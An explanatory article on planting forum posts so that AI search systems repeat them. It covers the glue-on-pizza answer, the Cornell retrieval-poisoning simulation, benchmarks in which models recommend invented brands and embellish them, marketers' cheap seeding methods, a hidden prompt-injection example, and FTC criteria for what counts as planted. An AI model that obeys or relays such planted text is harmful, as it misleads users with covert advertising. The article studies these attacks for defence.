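# Why it is hard to moderate forum posts planted to influence AI answers

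## How a forum comment ends up in an AI answer

Retrieval poisoning means placing text where an AI system will retrieve it, in order to change the system's answers. During retrieval, the system searches for web pages and gives their text to its language model to use when writing an answer. ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews (the summaries above Google's ordinary results) work this way. So do deep-research agents, which run many searches on one question and write a report with citations. Many of the pages these systems find contain user-generated content (UGC), meaning text, video or edits that the public posts on sites such as Reddit, Wikipedia, Quora or YouTube. Anyone who can comment on a Reddit thread can therefore add to the material an AI system uses to write its answers.

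Moderators, the volunteers who set and enforce the rules of Reddit's separate communities (subreddits), do much of the work of keeping such comments out. They look for planted text, which is presented as an independent opinion but serves an interest hidden from the reader. But an honest post, which gives its author's real view and hides no such interest, can have exactly the same wording, and AI systems repeat both.

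### One comment, step by step

The best-known case began as a joke by a Reddit user called "fucksmith". Around 2013, he or she replied to a thread titled "My cheese slides off the pizza too easily" with the advice to mix glue into the sauce. In May 2024, Google's AI Overviews, which had just opened to everyone in the United States, told people with the same problem to add an eighth of a cup of non-toxic glue. The Daily Dot's *Google's news AI search pulls answers from decade-old Reddit troll post* matched the answer to the comment. The comment had only eight upvotes, according to press coverage reproduced on downes.ca.

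A posted comment has to get into a collection of text that the AI system can search. Usually a search engine's crawler copies the page into its index. Some AI companies also pay to license Reddit's content. The ordinary index seems to have been enough for the glue comment, since Google's explanation of the episode, *AI Overviews*, describes a language model integrated with the same ranking systems as ordinary search.

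When somebody asks a question, the AI system turns it into one or more search queries, collects candidate pages, ranks them and passes some of their text to the model. How much of a thread reaches the model varies. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, examined three open-source research agents and found that Reddit blocks the simple page requests they make, so by default they get only the snippet of about 25 words that a search engine prints under a result. An agent that gets the whole thread has to shorten it. Of the three, Co-STORM keeps 1,000 words of everything it has gathered in a turn, and OmniThink splits pages into pieces of about 1,000 characters and keeps the three closest in meaning to the section it is writing. A comment far down a long thread may never reach the model, but a sentence in the snippet can be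 a third or more of what the model receives from that page.

The queries can also be narrower than what the user typed. Mohanadasan (2026), in *ChatGPT Searches Individual Subreddits By Name*, recorded ChatGPT searching one subreddit with a window of 3,650 days, so the search could return comments up to ten years old. That subreddit supplied six of the answer's eight citations.

Finally, the model writes an answer from the retrieved text and attaches links. In the glue case, it treated a joke as a recipe, which Google attributed to "sarcastic or troll-y content from discussion forums". Google's explanation of another odd answer from the same weeks is more useful for understanding planted text. Someone had asked how many rocks to eat, and because almost no serious page deals with that question, there was little to retrieve except a piece of satire. A single page has more influence on the answer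 when fewer pages cover the subject.

The glue answer no longer appears. Google limited the use of satire, and of user-generated content in answers where it could mislead, and when reporters at Fortune (2024) tried similar searches, they got no AI Overview. Nobody had planned the answer. Fortune compared it with Googlebombing, an old prank in which people linked to a page with a chosen phrase until the page rose in Google's results, but observed that this time nobody other than Google was responsible.

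In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) at Fudan University took the same route on purpose. They invented a concept that no web page mentioned and published articles about it on sites that AI search platforms already cited often. They then asked ten such platforms about it every day. Eight cited the articles within a week, the fastest after about a day and the slowest after more than five. The team deleted all the articles on day 11, but several platforms, including ByteDance's assistant Doubao, kept citing them in the following days, which suggests that AI answers can also keep citing a forum comment after a moderator removes it.

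An invented concept is the easiest case because nothing competes with it. Once a platform had begun citing the articles, 63% of its answers cited them and 32% repeated one of the distinctive phrases the team had included as markers. When the team pushed an opinion on a subject people already discussed, only three platforms cited it, and the markers appeared in 3.5% of the later answers. An AI answer can cite an article without repeating its claims, and on a widely discussed subject, getting a claim repeated is much harder than getting a citation.

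### Retrieval poisoning and its neighbours

After the glue answer some people blamed Google for training its model on Reddit posts, as Popular Science's *Google's AI Overview tells you to eat glue. (Don't.)* reported. That was probably the wrong culprit, since the system had looked the comment up. Four practices are easy to run together here:

- Retrieval poisoning changes the pages that a system looks up when it answers. Zhang and colleagues, in a simulation that left the live web alone, added one sentence praising an invented restaurant, Sol Azteca, to the snippet of a real Reddit thread about food in Austin, and the agent recommended the restaurant.
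- Training-data poisoning changes the text from which a developer builds a model, so that the effect sits in the model itself and needs no search. An example would be a false claim about a medicine, spread over thousands of pages in the hope that next year's model learns it.
- Prompt injection is text that gives the model orders. A shop might hide a line on its page telling AI assistants to ignore every other shop.
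- Ordinary search spam is aimed at people who click on search results. 404 Media's *AI Is Poisoning Reddit to Promote Products and Game Google* described sellers of "parasite SEO" in 2024, who advised buying old, well-regarded Reddit accounts and commenting with links under threads that already ranked high on Google.

One comment can serve two of these purposes. A plug written in 2024 for people arriving from Google is still on the page when an AI system retrieves it in 2026. Prompt injection is less closely related because it relies on commands. A planted recommendation contains only text that looks like evidence, so a filter that looks for commands will not detect it.

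### Why AI systems draw on forums

Forums hold advice from people who have used a product, and that is hard to find elsewhere. A manufacturer's site, for example, will not tell a buyer which part breaks first. Google called forums "a great source of authentic, first-hand information" in the post that explained the glue answer. Searchers already valued them too, and 404 Media noted that people had been adding "Reddit" to their Google searches for years. *Exposing Citation Vulnerabilities in Generative Engines* (Mochizuki, Komatsu and colleagues, 2025) studies how easily outsiders can get text into AI answers, but still argues that answers about products should cite third-party reviews as well as the official page.

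Google pays Reddit $60 million a year for its content, a price that 404 Media mocked in its headline on the glue story. OpenAI also has a content deal with Reddit. *Reddit se replantea su acuerdo millonario con Google* (Qué!, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Reddit was debating whether to renew its deal with Google, because AI answers keep people on Google's page who would once have clicked through to the forum.

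The advice in forum posts is not always first-hand. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, collected the pages that four AI search engines cited on politics, health and the environment, and checked them with a detector of machine-written text. The detector classified about 16% of all the cited sources, and 12% of the 520 Reddit pages, as AI-written. These figures don't show why the pages were written, since plenty of people use a chatbot to tidy up an honest post.

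### How much of what they cite is Reddit

Most published figures on which sources AI answers cite come from marketing firms such as Semrush and Ahrefs, which sell tools for tracking brands in those answers and choose which questions to track. Independent counts are rarer. Pew Research Center studied Google searches that Americans made in March 2025 and found that Wikipedia, YouTube and Reddit together supplied 15% of the sources in AI summaries and 17% of those in ordinary results. Reddit alone accounted for about 5% of the links in each, according to The Decoder. Liu and colleagues put a fixed set of questions to their ten platforms in March 2026 and collected 17,211 citations, 572 of them to Reddit.

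Pagadala (2026), in *User First Intelligence*, is a mixed case because it is an academic analysis of Ahrefs' data. It covers answers in October 2026 that name large American companies. Semrush's figure of 11.3%, which eMarketer's *Reddit's GEO crackdown could raise the stakes for AI visibility strategies* repeated in July, is far higher than the rest, but it measures the share of answers in which Reddit appears at all. An answer often has ten or more citations, so Reddit's share of citations could be much smaller.

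| Who counted | AI system | What the figure measures | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, March 2025 | Google's AI summaries | Reddit's share of links | about 5% |
| Liu and colleagues, March 2026 | Ten platforms, six of them Chinese | Reddit's share of citations | 3.3% |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | Gemini Deep Research | Reddit's share of citations | about 7% |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | OpenAI Deep Research | Share of citations going to UGC of any kind | 0.4% |
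| Pagadala, October 2026 | Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode | Median share of citations going to forums and question sites | 5.7% |
| Pagadala, October 2026 | ChatGPT, Copilot, Perplexity and Gemini | Median share of citations going to forums and question sites | 1.1% |
| Semrush, reported July 2026 | ChatGPT Search, Perplexity and Google AI Mode | Share of answers in which Reddit appears | 11.3% |

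The figure of around 30% that Zhang and colleagues quote for user-generated content should be read cautiously, because it comes from one system's answers on one subject. Its source is a 2025 paper by Mochizuki and colleagues, which sorted citations by how hard it is for an outsider to publish on the site. The easiest class includes Reddit, X, personal blogs and any other site that requires only registration. This class made up 30.9% of Gemini's citations on American party politics, but only 7.2% of those from OpenAI's model on the Japanese questions. A follow-up by Mochizuki, Noguchi and Komatsu (2026), *Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes*, used answers from May 2026 and found 12.9% for Gemini on American parties and at most 0.1% for GPT-5. The two papers do not show a trend, because the questions and the Gemini version had both changed. Most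 of the authors work at QueryLift, a Tokyo company, though the papers' methods and data are public.

For forum citations, the company behind the AI system clearly matters more than any average. Google's products cite forums and video much more than ChatGPT does. ChatGPT's citations of Reddit dropped again in August 2026, and Southern (2026), in *Why Reddit's ChatGPT Citation Drop Isn't Fully Explained*, considers the reasons unsettled. Citations also vary by subject. In Pagadala's data, Reddit was the outside site that ChatGPT cited most for makers of everyday consumer goods, but not for any of the other ten sectors. A forum's share of citations can be small overall but large on questions where somebody has a product to sell.

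### The trade in AI visibility

Generative engine optimization (GEO), or answer engine optimization, is the business of getting a brand mentioned or cited in AI answers. Much of it is routine, such as rewriting a client's own web pages so that AI systems quote them, or tracking how often a chatbot names the client. Liu and colleagues found 13 providers, five selling to the English-language market and eight to the Chinese one. Entry prices in the English-language market ranged from $29 to $2,500 a month. Most of the 13 advertised monitoring and writing, and a minority offered to spread posts across forums and media sites. Profound, one of the English-language firms, passed a valuation of $1 billion in February 2026, according to *Reddit is cracking down on AI marketing slop with its own AI*, a Bloomberg report published in The Star that July.

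Planting posts can be very cheap. Liu and colleagues made up a medical imaging technique, posed as researchers seeking publicity for it, and paid a vendor $14. Within 28 minutes, the vendor had put 13 posts on five Chinese sites, using accounts that had previously posted about unrelated lines of business. Within the next hour, the chatbot Doubao cited one of the posts and repeated the invented terms. This was a single purchase on a topic with no competition, so it doesn't establish a success rate, but it shows the whole process from payment to AI answer.

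Shanzila Ahmed, whose startup ReachLLM works on clients' AI citations, told Bloomberg that ChatGPT had cited some of her agency's Reddit posts within a day, and that Reddit had since taken some of the same posts down. Her answer to the removals was, "We just need to keep pushing out good new content at regular intervals". She also said that some customers in niche industries had gained citations by founding their own subreddits, which puts those customers in charge of moderation.

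### Who moderates Reddit

Reddit splits moderation between paid staff and volunteers, who run the subreddits. The volunteers write each community's rules, remove posts, ban accounts and set up filters that automatically hold back or delete anything matching a pattern they choose, such as a link to a particular shop or an account that is a few hours old. Reddit had more than 60,000 moderators active on an average day in December 2023, according to a company figure in *Mods react as Reddit kicks some of them out again*.

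Reddit's staff moderate the whole site with their own tools. In July 2026 Reddit said that its systems check for warning signs when someone creates an account, and that it uses large language models to find coordinated fake enthusiasm that older software missed. By its own count, its automated systems caught 25,000 spammy posts and comments a day in the first quarter of 2026. Besides keeping its users' trust, Reddit has a commercial motive to stop planted comments. Advertising brought in 94% of its 2025 revenue, as eMarketer points out, and a brand that plants comments is not buying advertisements.

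In the second half of 2025, people posted more than 2.2 billion posts and comments on Reddit, and moderators and staff removed over 150 million, or about one in fifteen, according to a TorrentFreak article reposted on chat.macaw.me. Volunteers made more than 52% of the removals. These totals don't separate planted posts from other removed posts. The closest thing to a breakdown is two years older and comes from the 2024 report that 404 Media described. In that report, two thirds of takedowns were for spam and 2.7% were for "content manipulation", and software made about three quarters of all removals automatically. A Reddit spokesperson told 404 Media that covert product plugs could fall under either category.

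Once a comment survives moderation, Google or OpenAI decides whether to use the thread as a source, under rules that Reddit's volunteer moderators and staff do not control. Liu and colleagues call this mismatch a citation–governance gap, and it is wider on some sites than on others. They tried to open accounts and post on 22 sites that AI platforms cite, and 15 had only low or medium barriers to both. Reddit was one of the stricter sites. An email address was enough to join, but new accounts faced minimum scores for karma (points that reflect other users' votes) and communities that were quick to delete posts. Reddit was the most-cited source on both Google's AI search and Grok, but the team did not include it among the nine sites in its main publishing experiment.

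## How much planted text it takes to change an answer

About 13 words planted on one page can be enough to change an AI system's answer, provided the system retrieves that page. This is the best-known result of the simulation that Zhang and colleagues ran at Cornell Tech. But their agents often failed to retrieve the altered page, and when they did retrieve it, they left the planted product out of their answers about half the time or more.

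### The experiment

The team wanted questions that tend to bring up forum threads and on which a manipulated answer could do harm. They wrote 230 and expanded them to 4,334 by changing place and product names and by rephrasing them, since someone who plants a comment can't know how a stranger will word the question. To save money, they tested only 176 questions on 11 topics, including cancelling Comcast's Xfinity internet service, brunch in Detroit, dating apps for divorced men over 50, and whether a Roomba is better than a Dyson.

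Three open-source research agents answered the questions. STORM looks at a question from three perspectives and searches several times for each. Co-STORM runs a discussion between AI agents and saves what they cite to a shared knowledge base. OmniThink builds a branching map of the subject. All three searched Google and wrote their reports with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024.

For each topic, the team invented something to promote, such as a cancellation service called CancelEase or a cryptocurrency called BananaCoin. A program called GeoStorm intercepted each agent's search results. It added the planted text only when the agent's own searches brought up a chosen page, and put it at the end of what the agent received from that page.

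In the Sol Azteca example, GeoStorm adds a 13-word sentence to the thread from r/austinfood, telling readers to choose the invented restaurant for authentic cuisine. The agent's report, quoted in 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*, then describes Sol Azteca as "highly recommended" and links to the thread. The planted sentence doesn't mention any other diners, so the model added the suggestion that the restaurant was popular.

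In a longer version of the example, GeoStorm added about 100 words to a full copy of the thread, and OmniThink wrote the report. The report named three real restaurants, Matt's El Rancho, Suerte and El Naranjo, when the thread had no planted text. When the text was added, the introduction presented Sol Azteca, an invented restaurant, as a place that locals consistently highlight. The links attached to that praise led to the websites of Suerte and Matt's El Rancho, which had nothing about Sol Azteca.

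### Recurrence, exposure and mention rate

One comment can affect many answers because related questions often bring up the same page. Zhang and colleagues found that a single page could be retrieved for up to 48% of related questions. They counted a page as recurring if it was retrieved for at least two questions on a topic. STORM, which retrieves the most pages, had 163 recurring pages of user-generated content across the 11 topics, compared with 54 for Co-STORM and 40 for OmniThink. STORM's count varied widely by topic, with 48 such pages about cancelling Comcast and only one about weight-loss supplements.

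Exposure happens when an agent retrieves a page carrying planted text and the altered text reaches the agent. The exposure rate is the share of runs in which this happens. The mention rate is the share of reports that name the planted product, and the conditional mention rate counts only the runs with exposure. The three are related by a simple product:

mention rate = exposure rate × conditional mention rate

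The full formula has a second term for reports that name the product without exposure. That term is zero here because the products don't exist, and no agent named one without retrieving the planted text. With one altered page, Co-STORM retrieved the page in 60.6% of runs (the exposure rate) and named the product in 50.6% of those runs (the conditional mention rate), so about 30.7% of all runs ended in a report naming the product.

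Using an invented product makes the measurement clean, but this design cannot estimate how much a planted comment would raise a real brand's usual mention rate, since an agent might well name that brand anyway. A mention is also a fairly easy standard to meet, because the name only has to appear somewhere in the report.

### What 13 words did

The table shows results for about 13 words of planted text in search snippets, except in the last column, which shows results for about 130 words added to full Reddit threads.

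| Agent | Exposure, one page | Conditional mention rate, one page | Mention rate, one page | Conditional mention rate, three pages | Conditional mention rate, three full threads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% | 61.9% | 52.5% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% | 52.4% | 40.6% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% | 41.7% | 29.7% |

The headline range of 38–51% comes from the one-page conditional column of the results table in Zhang and colleagues' paper, and it counts mentions after exposure. It is easy to misread, partly because they call it a citation rate in their abstract. *Security of Deep Research Agents*, a later survey by Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), repeats that label and applies the range to all reports, for which the correct range is 22–37%. Help Net Security's *Using Reddit to manipulate AI search results is surprisingly easy* reported this correctly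 in June 2026.

404 Media covered an early draft that month and reported that research agents cite user-generated content for roughly half of queries and that it supplies nearly a quarter of citations. Neither figure matches the current paper, in which 17–19% of the open agents' citations go to such content. The reporter may have been thinking of the 48% recurrence figure and the 17–23% share of retrieved pages.

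Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that "the bottleneck is exposure, not persuasion" holds for citations in Co-STORM, which cited the altered page every time it retrieved it, but their results for mentions contradict it. All three agents had a lower conditional mention rate than exposure rate, so the planted product was more likely to fail after retrieval than before it. In Co-STORM, a typical failure was a report that cited the altered thread but didn't mention the product.

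The agents' designs explain some of the differences. Co-STORM takes in every snippet it retrieves without checking the content. OmniThink selects text by closeness in meaning, so a planted sentence first has to outrank everything else the agent found. STORM falls between the two because its simulated experts pick up the planted text in only some conversations.

Altering three pages instead of one raised exposure in all three agents, and conditional mention rates rose to 42–62%. But when GeoStorm altered every retrieved page from a subreddit or similar community, OmniThink's overall rate was slightly lower than with one page, because its conditional mention rate fell to 23.1% even as its exposure rose to 86.4%.

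### Longer text and full threads

The team tested the effect of length on the Comcast topic alone. When the planted text was about eight words long, the agents usually cited the page but named the product in only 15–43% of exposed runs. At about 21 words, close to the length of an ordinary search snippet, Co-STORM named the product in every exposed run and STORM in 89%. Increasing the length to 131 words brought no further gain. OmniThink's rate varied between 25% and 50% with no clear pattern. Its percentages are all multiples of an eighth, which suggests it had only about eight exposed runs at each length.

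These single-topic figures are rough. For Co-STORM on the Comcast topic with about 13 words of planted text, the conditional mention rate is 72.2% in the length test but 41.2% in the main results. The set-up appears to be the same, so chance alone can probably move a single-topic result by tens of percentage points. The general pattern that one complete sentence has most of the effect of a long paragraph is more reliable than any single figure.

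The obvious weakness of the snippet test is that the model can hardly miss a planted sentence in so short a text, whereas an agent reading the whole thread would see it among hundreds of others. To test this, Zhang and colleagues took full threads from a Reddit archive and added about 130 words at the end. The planted text made up 0.5–3.9% of everything the agent retrieved, and the conditional mention rate was still 30–53%.

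The paper compares the full-thread test with the one-page snippet test and finds little loss for Co-STORM. But the full-thread test altered three pages, so the three-page snippet results are the fairer comparison. Compared with those, the effect was 9 to 12 points smaller for every agent, even with ten times as much planted text. Full threads weaken the effect but come nowhere near removing it.

### Why the topic matters

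The same kind of sentence worked very well on some subjects and badly on others. After exposure, STORM mentioned the invented roadside-assistance company in every report on alternatives to the AAA, the American motoring club, but never mentioned BananaCoin. Co-STORM mentioned the invented brunch restaurant in 89% of exposed runs and the invented rival to the Roomba and the Dyson in 14%.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that an unknown name is more likely to get into a report when it fits the subject. Another local towing firm is unremarkable, but an unknown cryptocurrency stands out in a report on investments. The wording of the question probably matters too, since "Which is better, A or B?" leaves little room for C, while a request for brunch spots calls for a list. But most topics had only 11 questions, so a single report can change a topic's percentage by about ten points.

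Exposure varied at least as much. The two general supplement topics, building muscle and losing weight, had almost no exposure because few forum pages came up repeatedly. This might suggest health questions are fairly safe.

A separate test makes that look doubtful. The team collected Reddit posts by people deciding whether to take research peptides such as BPC-157, or to take prescription drugs such as metformin and rapamycin to try to live longer. There is little formal evidence on these uses. The team used a language model to turn the posts into 460 questions that a person might ask a research agent. The planted text was a short testimonial whose writer claimed to have been disappointed by the real compound and to have felt better after switching to a made-up one.

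The agent retrieved an altered page for 99 of the 460 questions and named the non-existent compound in 46 reports. That is 10% of all the questions and 46% of those for which it retrieved an altered page, which is within the range of the main experiment. Since the questions came from Reddit posts, searches for them may bring up Reddit more often than searches for the average health question.

In one of the reports, a single made-up testimonial became part of a real statistic about patients. The clean version summarised 42 reviews of a drug on Drugs.com and noted that 19% of users had not found it very effective. The altered version added that some of that 19% had switched to the invented compound and got better results.

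### Newer models

GPT-4o-mini was an old and small model by the time the paper came out, so better models may not have the same problem. Several 2026 benchmarks provide relevant evidence, although none repeats the Cornell design.

Luo and Chen (2026), in *One Polluted Page Is Enough*, saved ten real search results, mostly in Chinese, for each of 225 products and replaced the leading brand on some of the pages with an invented one. When they altered the top three pages, 12 models recommended the invented brand in 13% to 74% of cases. Larger models were not reliably better, and Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended the invented brand about three times as often as the smaller Gemini 3 Flash.

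Luo and Chen also tested single pages, using six open-weights models (ones that anyone can download) and questions about electronics and appliances. The models named the invented brand in 2–27% of cases when the altered page ranked first, and in 1–4% when it ranked lower. In the study's Chinese search results, user-generated content such as forum posts ranked first for 52% of the questions.

The swap is a harsher test than a comment because it transfers the page's praise of a real brand to the fake one. Luo and Chen also added a promotional passage to an otherwise intact page, which is much closer to what a comment does. This was the weakest of their three methods on average. They suspect that the real brands still named on the page draw the model's answer back to those brands.

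As in the Cornell tests, the results varied widely by subject. The models recommended invented restaurants in 82% of cases and invented supplements in 60%, but invented phones and computers in only 23%. The rate was lowest where the models already recommended the same real brands. They also added details that weren't in the planted text, as GPT-4o-mini had done with Sol Azteca. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both recommended a non-existent screen protector and described it as well regarded in technical communities, though none of the altered pages had mentioned this.

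In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested models on wholly fabricated search results about health, finance, law and consumer technology. Across six kinds of manipulation, Claude Sonnet 4.6 never recommended the planted product, GPT-5.4-mini recommended it in 0.8% of cases, and Gemini 3 Flash in 31.4%. They conclude that the choice of model matters most.

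Luo and Chen's results cast doubt on that conclusion, because they nearly reverse the order. Gemini 3 Flash was the hardest of their 12 models to fool, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the invented brand about half the time. The tests differ in language and subject, but the kind of page may matter most. Chen and colleagues observed Claude Sonnet flagging the fabricated results as possibly coordinated. Luo and Chen's altered pages were genuine apart from the brand name, and when they also tried fully invented pages, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the only model that did better on those than on the altered ones. A model that is good at spotting fake websites may be bad at spotting one false recommendation in a real thread, so a low score on Chen and colleagues' test is weak evidence that a model will resist planted forum comments.

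Both studies found that extra sources increase the effect. On Gemini 3 Flash, invented sources that seemed independent of each other succeeded 39% of the time with one source, 55% with two and 77% with three. Repeating a single source made no difference.

Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the test most like a research agent at work, in *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*. They mixed 770 planted pages about 154 invented brands into 72,039 real ones and let ten models choose their own searches. They counted a run as a failure only if the final answer described an invented brand favorably, a stricter measure than counting any mention. In the simplest version, where the planted pages made bare claims in the style of personal or community posts, the models failed in 27% to 60% of exposed runs. Claude Opus 4.8 failed in 30% and GPT-5.6-sol in 33%. When the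 pages added invented ratings, certificates and user feedback, their failure rates rose to 52% and 47%.

These are conditional rates, so they can be compared with the Cornell range of 38–51%, and they are not obviously lower. The comparison is rough because Bi and colleagues planted whole pages, about five for each brand. Still, the problem clearly persists in much newer models. One reason may be that, with ordinary instructions, the agents looked up and read independent evidence about the invented brand in only about 2% of exposed runs.

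It is unclear whether letting a model reason at length before answering helps. Turning reasoning on raised the failure rate by 18 and 9 points in the two small models Luo and Chen tested, but lowered it by 16 and 10 points in two different models that Bi and colleagues tested. The results might differ because only Bi and colleagues' models could run further searches, or because of the models themselves.

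Getting a product named is also much easier than getting it ranked first. In 3,520 simulated research runs, Luo and colleagues at Peking University counted only reports that made the planted product their top pick. Ordinary promotional text was nearly ineffective, while text that introduced a made-up criterion for comparing products succeeded in 16–28% of reports. The brands that Luo and Chen swapped in often reached first place, but they had taken the position of the page's leading brand. A lone comment in a thread doesn't have that advantage, so it is more likely to get a product listed further down.

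### Commercial agents and real forums

Zhang and colleagues put the same 176 questions to OpenAI Deep Research and Gemini Deep Research and counted the citations. User-generated content received 623 of Gemini's 5,157 citations (12.1%) and 3 of OpenAI's 748 (0.4%). The researchers did not attack any commercial product because they could not alter the pages that OpenAI's or Google's servers retrieve, and they considered it unethical to post planted text on the live web.

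The team infers that Gemini may be as vulnerable as the open agents. That is plausible, especially since one YouTube video about cancelling Xfinity appeared in Gemini's answers to 19 related questions. But citation counts don't measure how the model would respond to a planted sentence. OpenAI's low figure is encouraging but not conclusive, because an agent can be influenced by a page it reads without citing it.

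Direct evidence on commercial systems is scarce. Luo and colleagues reviewed 34 studies of attacks and defences and found none that had tested poisoning from start to finish on a commercial product. The live publishing tests by Liu and colleagues come close, though they mostly concerned invented concepts. In March 2026, a consumer-protection programme on Chinese state television invented a fitness tracker called Apollo-9 and spread fake expert reviews, rankings and testimonials for it online. According to Bi and colleagues, several chatbots then listed it among their top choices. This shows that planted text can change commercial chatbots' answers, but the campaign used far more than one comment, so it doesn't show whether a single comment would be enough.

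The Cornell simulation also differs from a real forum in ways that could make planted text look either less or more effective than it would be. The team placed the planted text at the end of each snippet or thread, and a comment near the top of a thread might do better. But GeoStorm guaranteed that the planted sentence would be in the snippet, whereas a real search engine shows only part of a long thread and would often leave that sentence out. The team could also see 80% of each topic's questions when it wrote its planted paragraphs, which probably inflates the results. And in a real thread, someone from Austin might reply that the restaurant doesn't exist, and the agent could retrieve that reply too.

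Above all, no moderator could remove GeoStorm's text. A Reddit comment has to stay up long enough for a search engine to copy it, and Zhang and colleagues did not measure how often that happens. The mention rate would also have to be multiplied by the share of planted comments that stay up that long. If moderators deleted half of them before any search engine copied them, and nothing else changed, Co-STORM's mention rate would drop from 30.7% to about 15%.

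## What makes a post planted rather than honest

A moderator who wants to delete planted posts first has to decide what counts as planted. The working definition is a post presented as an independent opinion but placed to serve an interest that the reader doesn't know about. People who complain about such posts usually also say that the claim is false, that somebody paid the author, that several accounts worked together, that a machine wrote the text, or that the author was writing for ChatGPT rather than for the forum's readers. Planted posts often have these features, but so do many harmless posts, and a planted post can have none of them.

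### The identical-comment test

Suppose two people reply to a thread about where to eat in Austin. Both write, "Best tacos I've had in this city, and they make the salsa fresh every morning." One ate there on Saturday, and the other owns the restaurant. If the salsa is fresh and the owner sincerely prefers his own tacos, the sentence is true in both posts.

The diner's comment is honest and the owner's is planted, though both have the same words and an AI system could give the same answer after retrieving either one. They differ in the author's relation to the restaurant, which readers would want to know because most would trust the owner's praise less. Zhang, of the Cornell study, told 404 Media that it is hard to tell planted comments from real users' comments by their content.

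The pair also provides a quick test for a definition. A criterion that both comments meet, or that both fail, can't be what makes one of them planted. The two comments differ only in the hidden connection. Both are true, nobody paid for either, each came from a single account, and both authors typed their own words. Both may even have hoped that an AI system would pick the comment up.

The owner could fix his comment by adding "I own the place, though." Such an admission is good evidence of a connection, but silence is no evidence that the author has none, since a diner with nothing to admit and an owner hiding his connection would both leave it out. A line such as "I'm not affiliated with them" is weak evidence too, because the owner could write it as easily as the diner.

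### False claims and paid authors

False posts are common on forums, and most serve no hidden interest. People misremember prices or blame the wrong part for a breakdown, and the glue-on-pizza advice was a joke. The taco owner's comment is planted but entirely true, so a moderator who removed only false claims would leave it up.

Recommendations also consist largely of opinion, which is hard to call false. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, faced this problem with its 2024 rule on fake reviews and testimonials. Its staff told businesses that the ban on false reviews covers lies about what happened when a person used a product, but not false claims to like it. That distinction is sensible for a court, but someone planting a comment can comply with the ban by trying the product once and keeping the praise vague.

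Payment is an imperfect criterion for calling a post planted, because a paid reviewer can be sincere. The FTC's *Guides Concerning Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023) include the case of a company that gives ordinary people a free product, such as a set of jumper cables, and $30 to review it on the company's website, and tells them they may be as negative as they like. A reviewer who loves the cables could write exactly what an unpaid buyer would have written. The FTC still considers the review likely to be deceptive if it doesn't disclose the payment.

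That seems right, because the reviewer's view is real but the payment is hidden. Taking the $30 doesn't make the post planted, but the reviewer should disclose it. If they do, the post is honest, and readers can decide how much to discount it.

Many planted posts are written by people who aren't paid for them. The taco owner wrote his own comment, and his sister might write one as a favor. Rewards needn't be cash, either. In another of the FTC's examples, a student earns points for posting about an advertiser's products and exchanges the points for concert tickets.

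### Coordination, machine writing and AI as the audience

A shop that emails all its recent customers to ask for reviews may prompt many similar posts within a few days. A moderator could mistake these for a campaign, though the customers have never met and all of them mean what they write. The FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024) exempts such general requests from its bans on obtaining fake reviews, because nobody could reasonably expect the shop to know which of the resulting posts were false. A shop that writes only to customers it believes are happy loses the exemption.

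Coordination can be deceptive even when each statement is true. If the taco owner posts his sentence from six accounts, he misleads people about both who he is and how many diners agree with him. But he can also plant a comment alone from one account, which leaves no coordination to find.

Machine writing is an even weaker sign that a post is planted. Someone who isn't confident in English might write a few notes about her physiotherapist and have a chatbot turn them into a paragraph, but the view and the experience are still hers. According to the marketing agency TechWyse's *Reddit's AI Spam Crackdown Turns Forum Seeding Into A Brand Safety Risk*, Reddit is concerned with whether a real person is behind the account, though individual communities can set stricter rules. The chatbot may, however, add a detail that never happened, such as a second visit, and the review then misstates her experience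 even though she isn't hiding any interest.

American regulators do not use machine writing as the test either. FTC staff say the 2024 rule does not ban all AI-generated avatars in marketing, and that an avatar's testimonial breaks the rule only if the underlying testimonial is fake or false. In 2024 the agency also acted against Rytr, a company that sold an AI tool for writing consumer reviews. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reports that the FTC later reopened the settled case and vacated the order on its own initiative, a step the firm calls exceptionally rare.

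It is easy to get people to write planted posts. In *Reddit GEO in 2026*, Tousseyn (2026) passes on a marketing agency's advice for avoiding a Reddit ban: use only humans, choose accounts with high karma, and mention the brand in one of every five to eight posts. Tousseyn writes for OtterlyAI, which sells software for tracking brands in AI answers. If a firm followed this advice without telling readers whom it worked for, even a perfect detector of machine-written text would not flag its posts.

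The remaining candidate, the intention to reach an AI system, does not separate planted posts from honest ones. In 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*, the moderators of r/biohackers, a subreddit about supplements and experimental drugs, complain that companies use the forum for answer engine optimization. But an unpaid fan of a small bakery might also write a careful review in the hope that ChatGPT will send it customers. That hope doesn't make her review planted, because she has no stake in the bakery and the review is what she really thinks. And a plug written only for people arriving from Google is planted even though its author never thought about AI.

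### Hidden interests

The FTC's Guides require disclosure when an endorser and a seller have a connection that "might materially affect the weight or credibility of the endorsement" and that the audience wouldn't reasonably expect. Lawyers call this a material connection. It can be a job, a family tie, a friendship, money, a free product or the chance of winning a prize. Disclosure is necessary once a significant minority of the audience wouldn't understand or expect the connection. For example, people assume that a film star in a television commercial is paid, but may not assume the same of a doctor posting on social media.

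In an FTC example that almost exactly matches the Reddit case, an employee of a robot manufacturer promotes its new product on a discussion board where nobody knows about the job. The FTC wants the employee to disclose the job clearly. An employee who discloses it isn't planting anything, however enthusiastic the post, although a subreddit may still remove the post under a rule against advertising. The opposite case is a dog owner who buys a new food with his own money and posts that it made his dog's coat shinier. He is an ordinary customer, so the FTC doesn't count his post as an endorsement.

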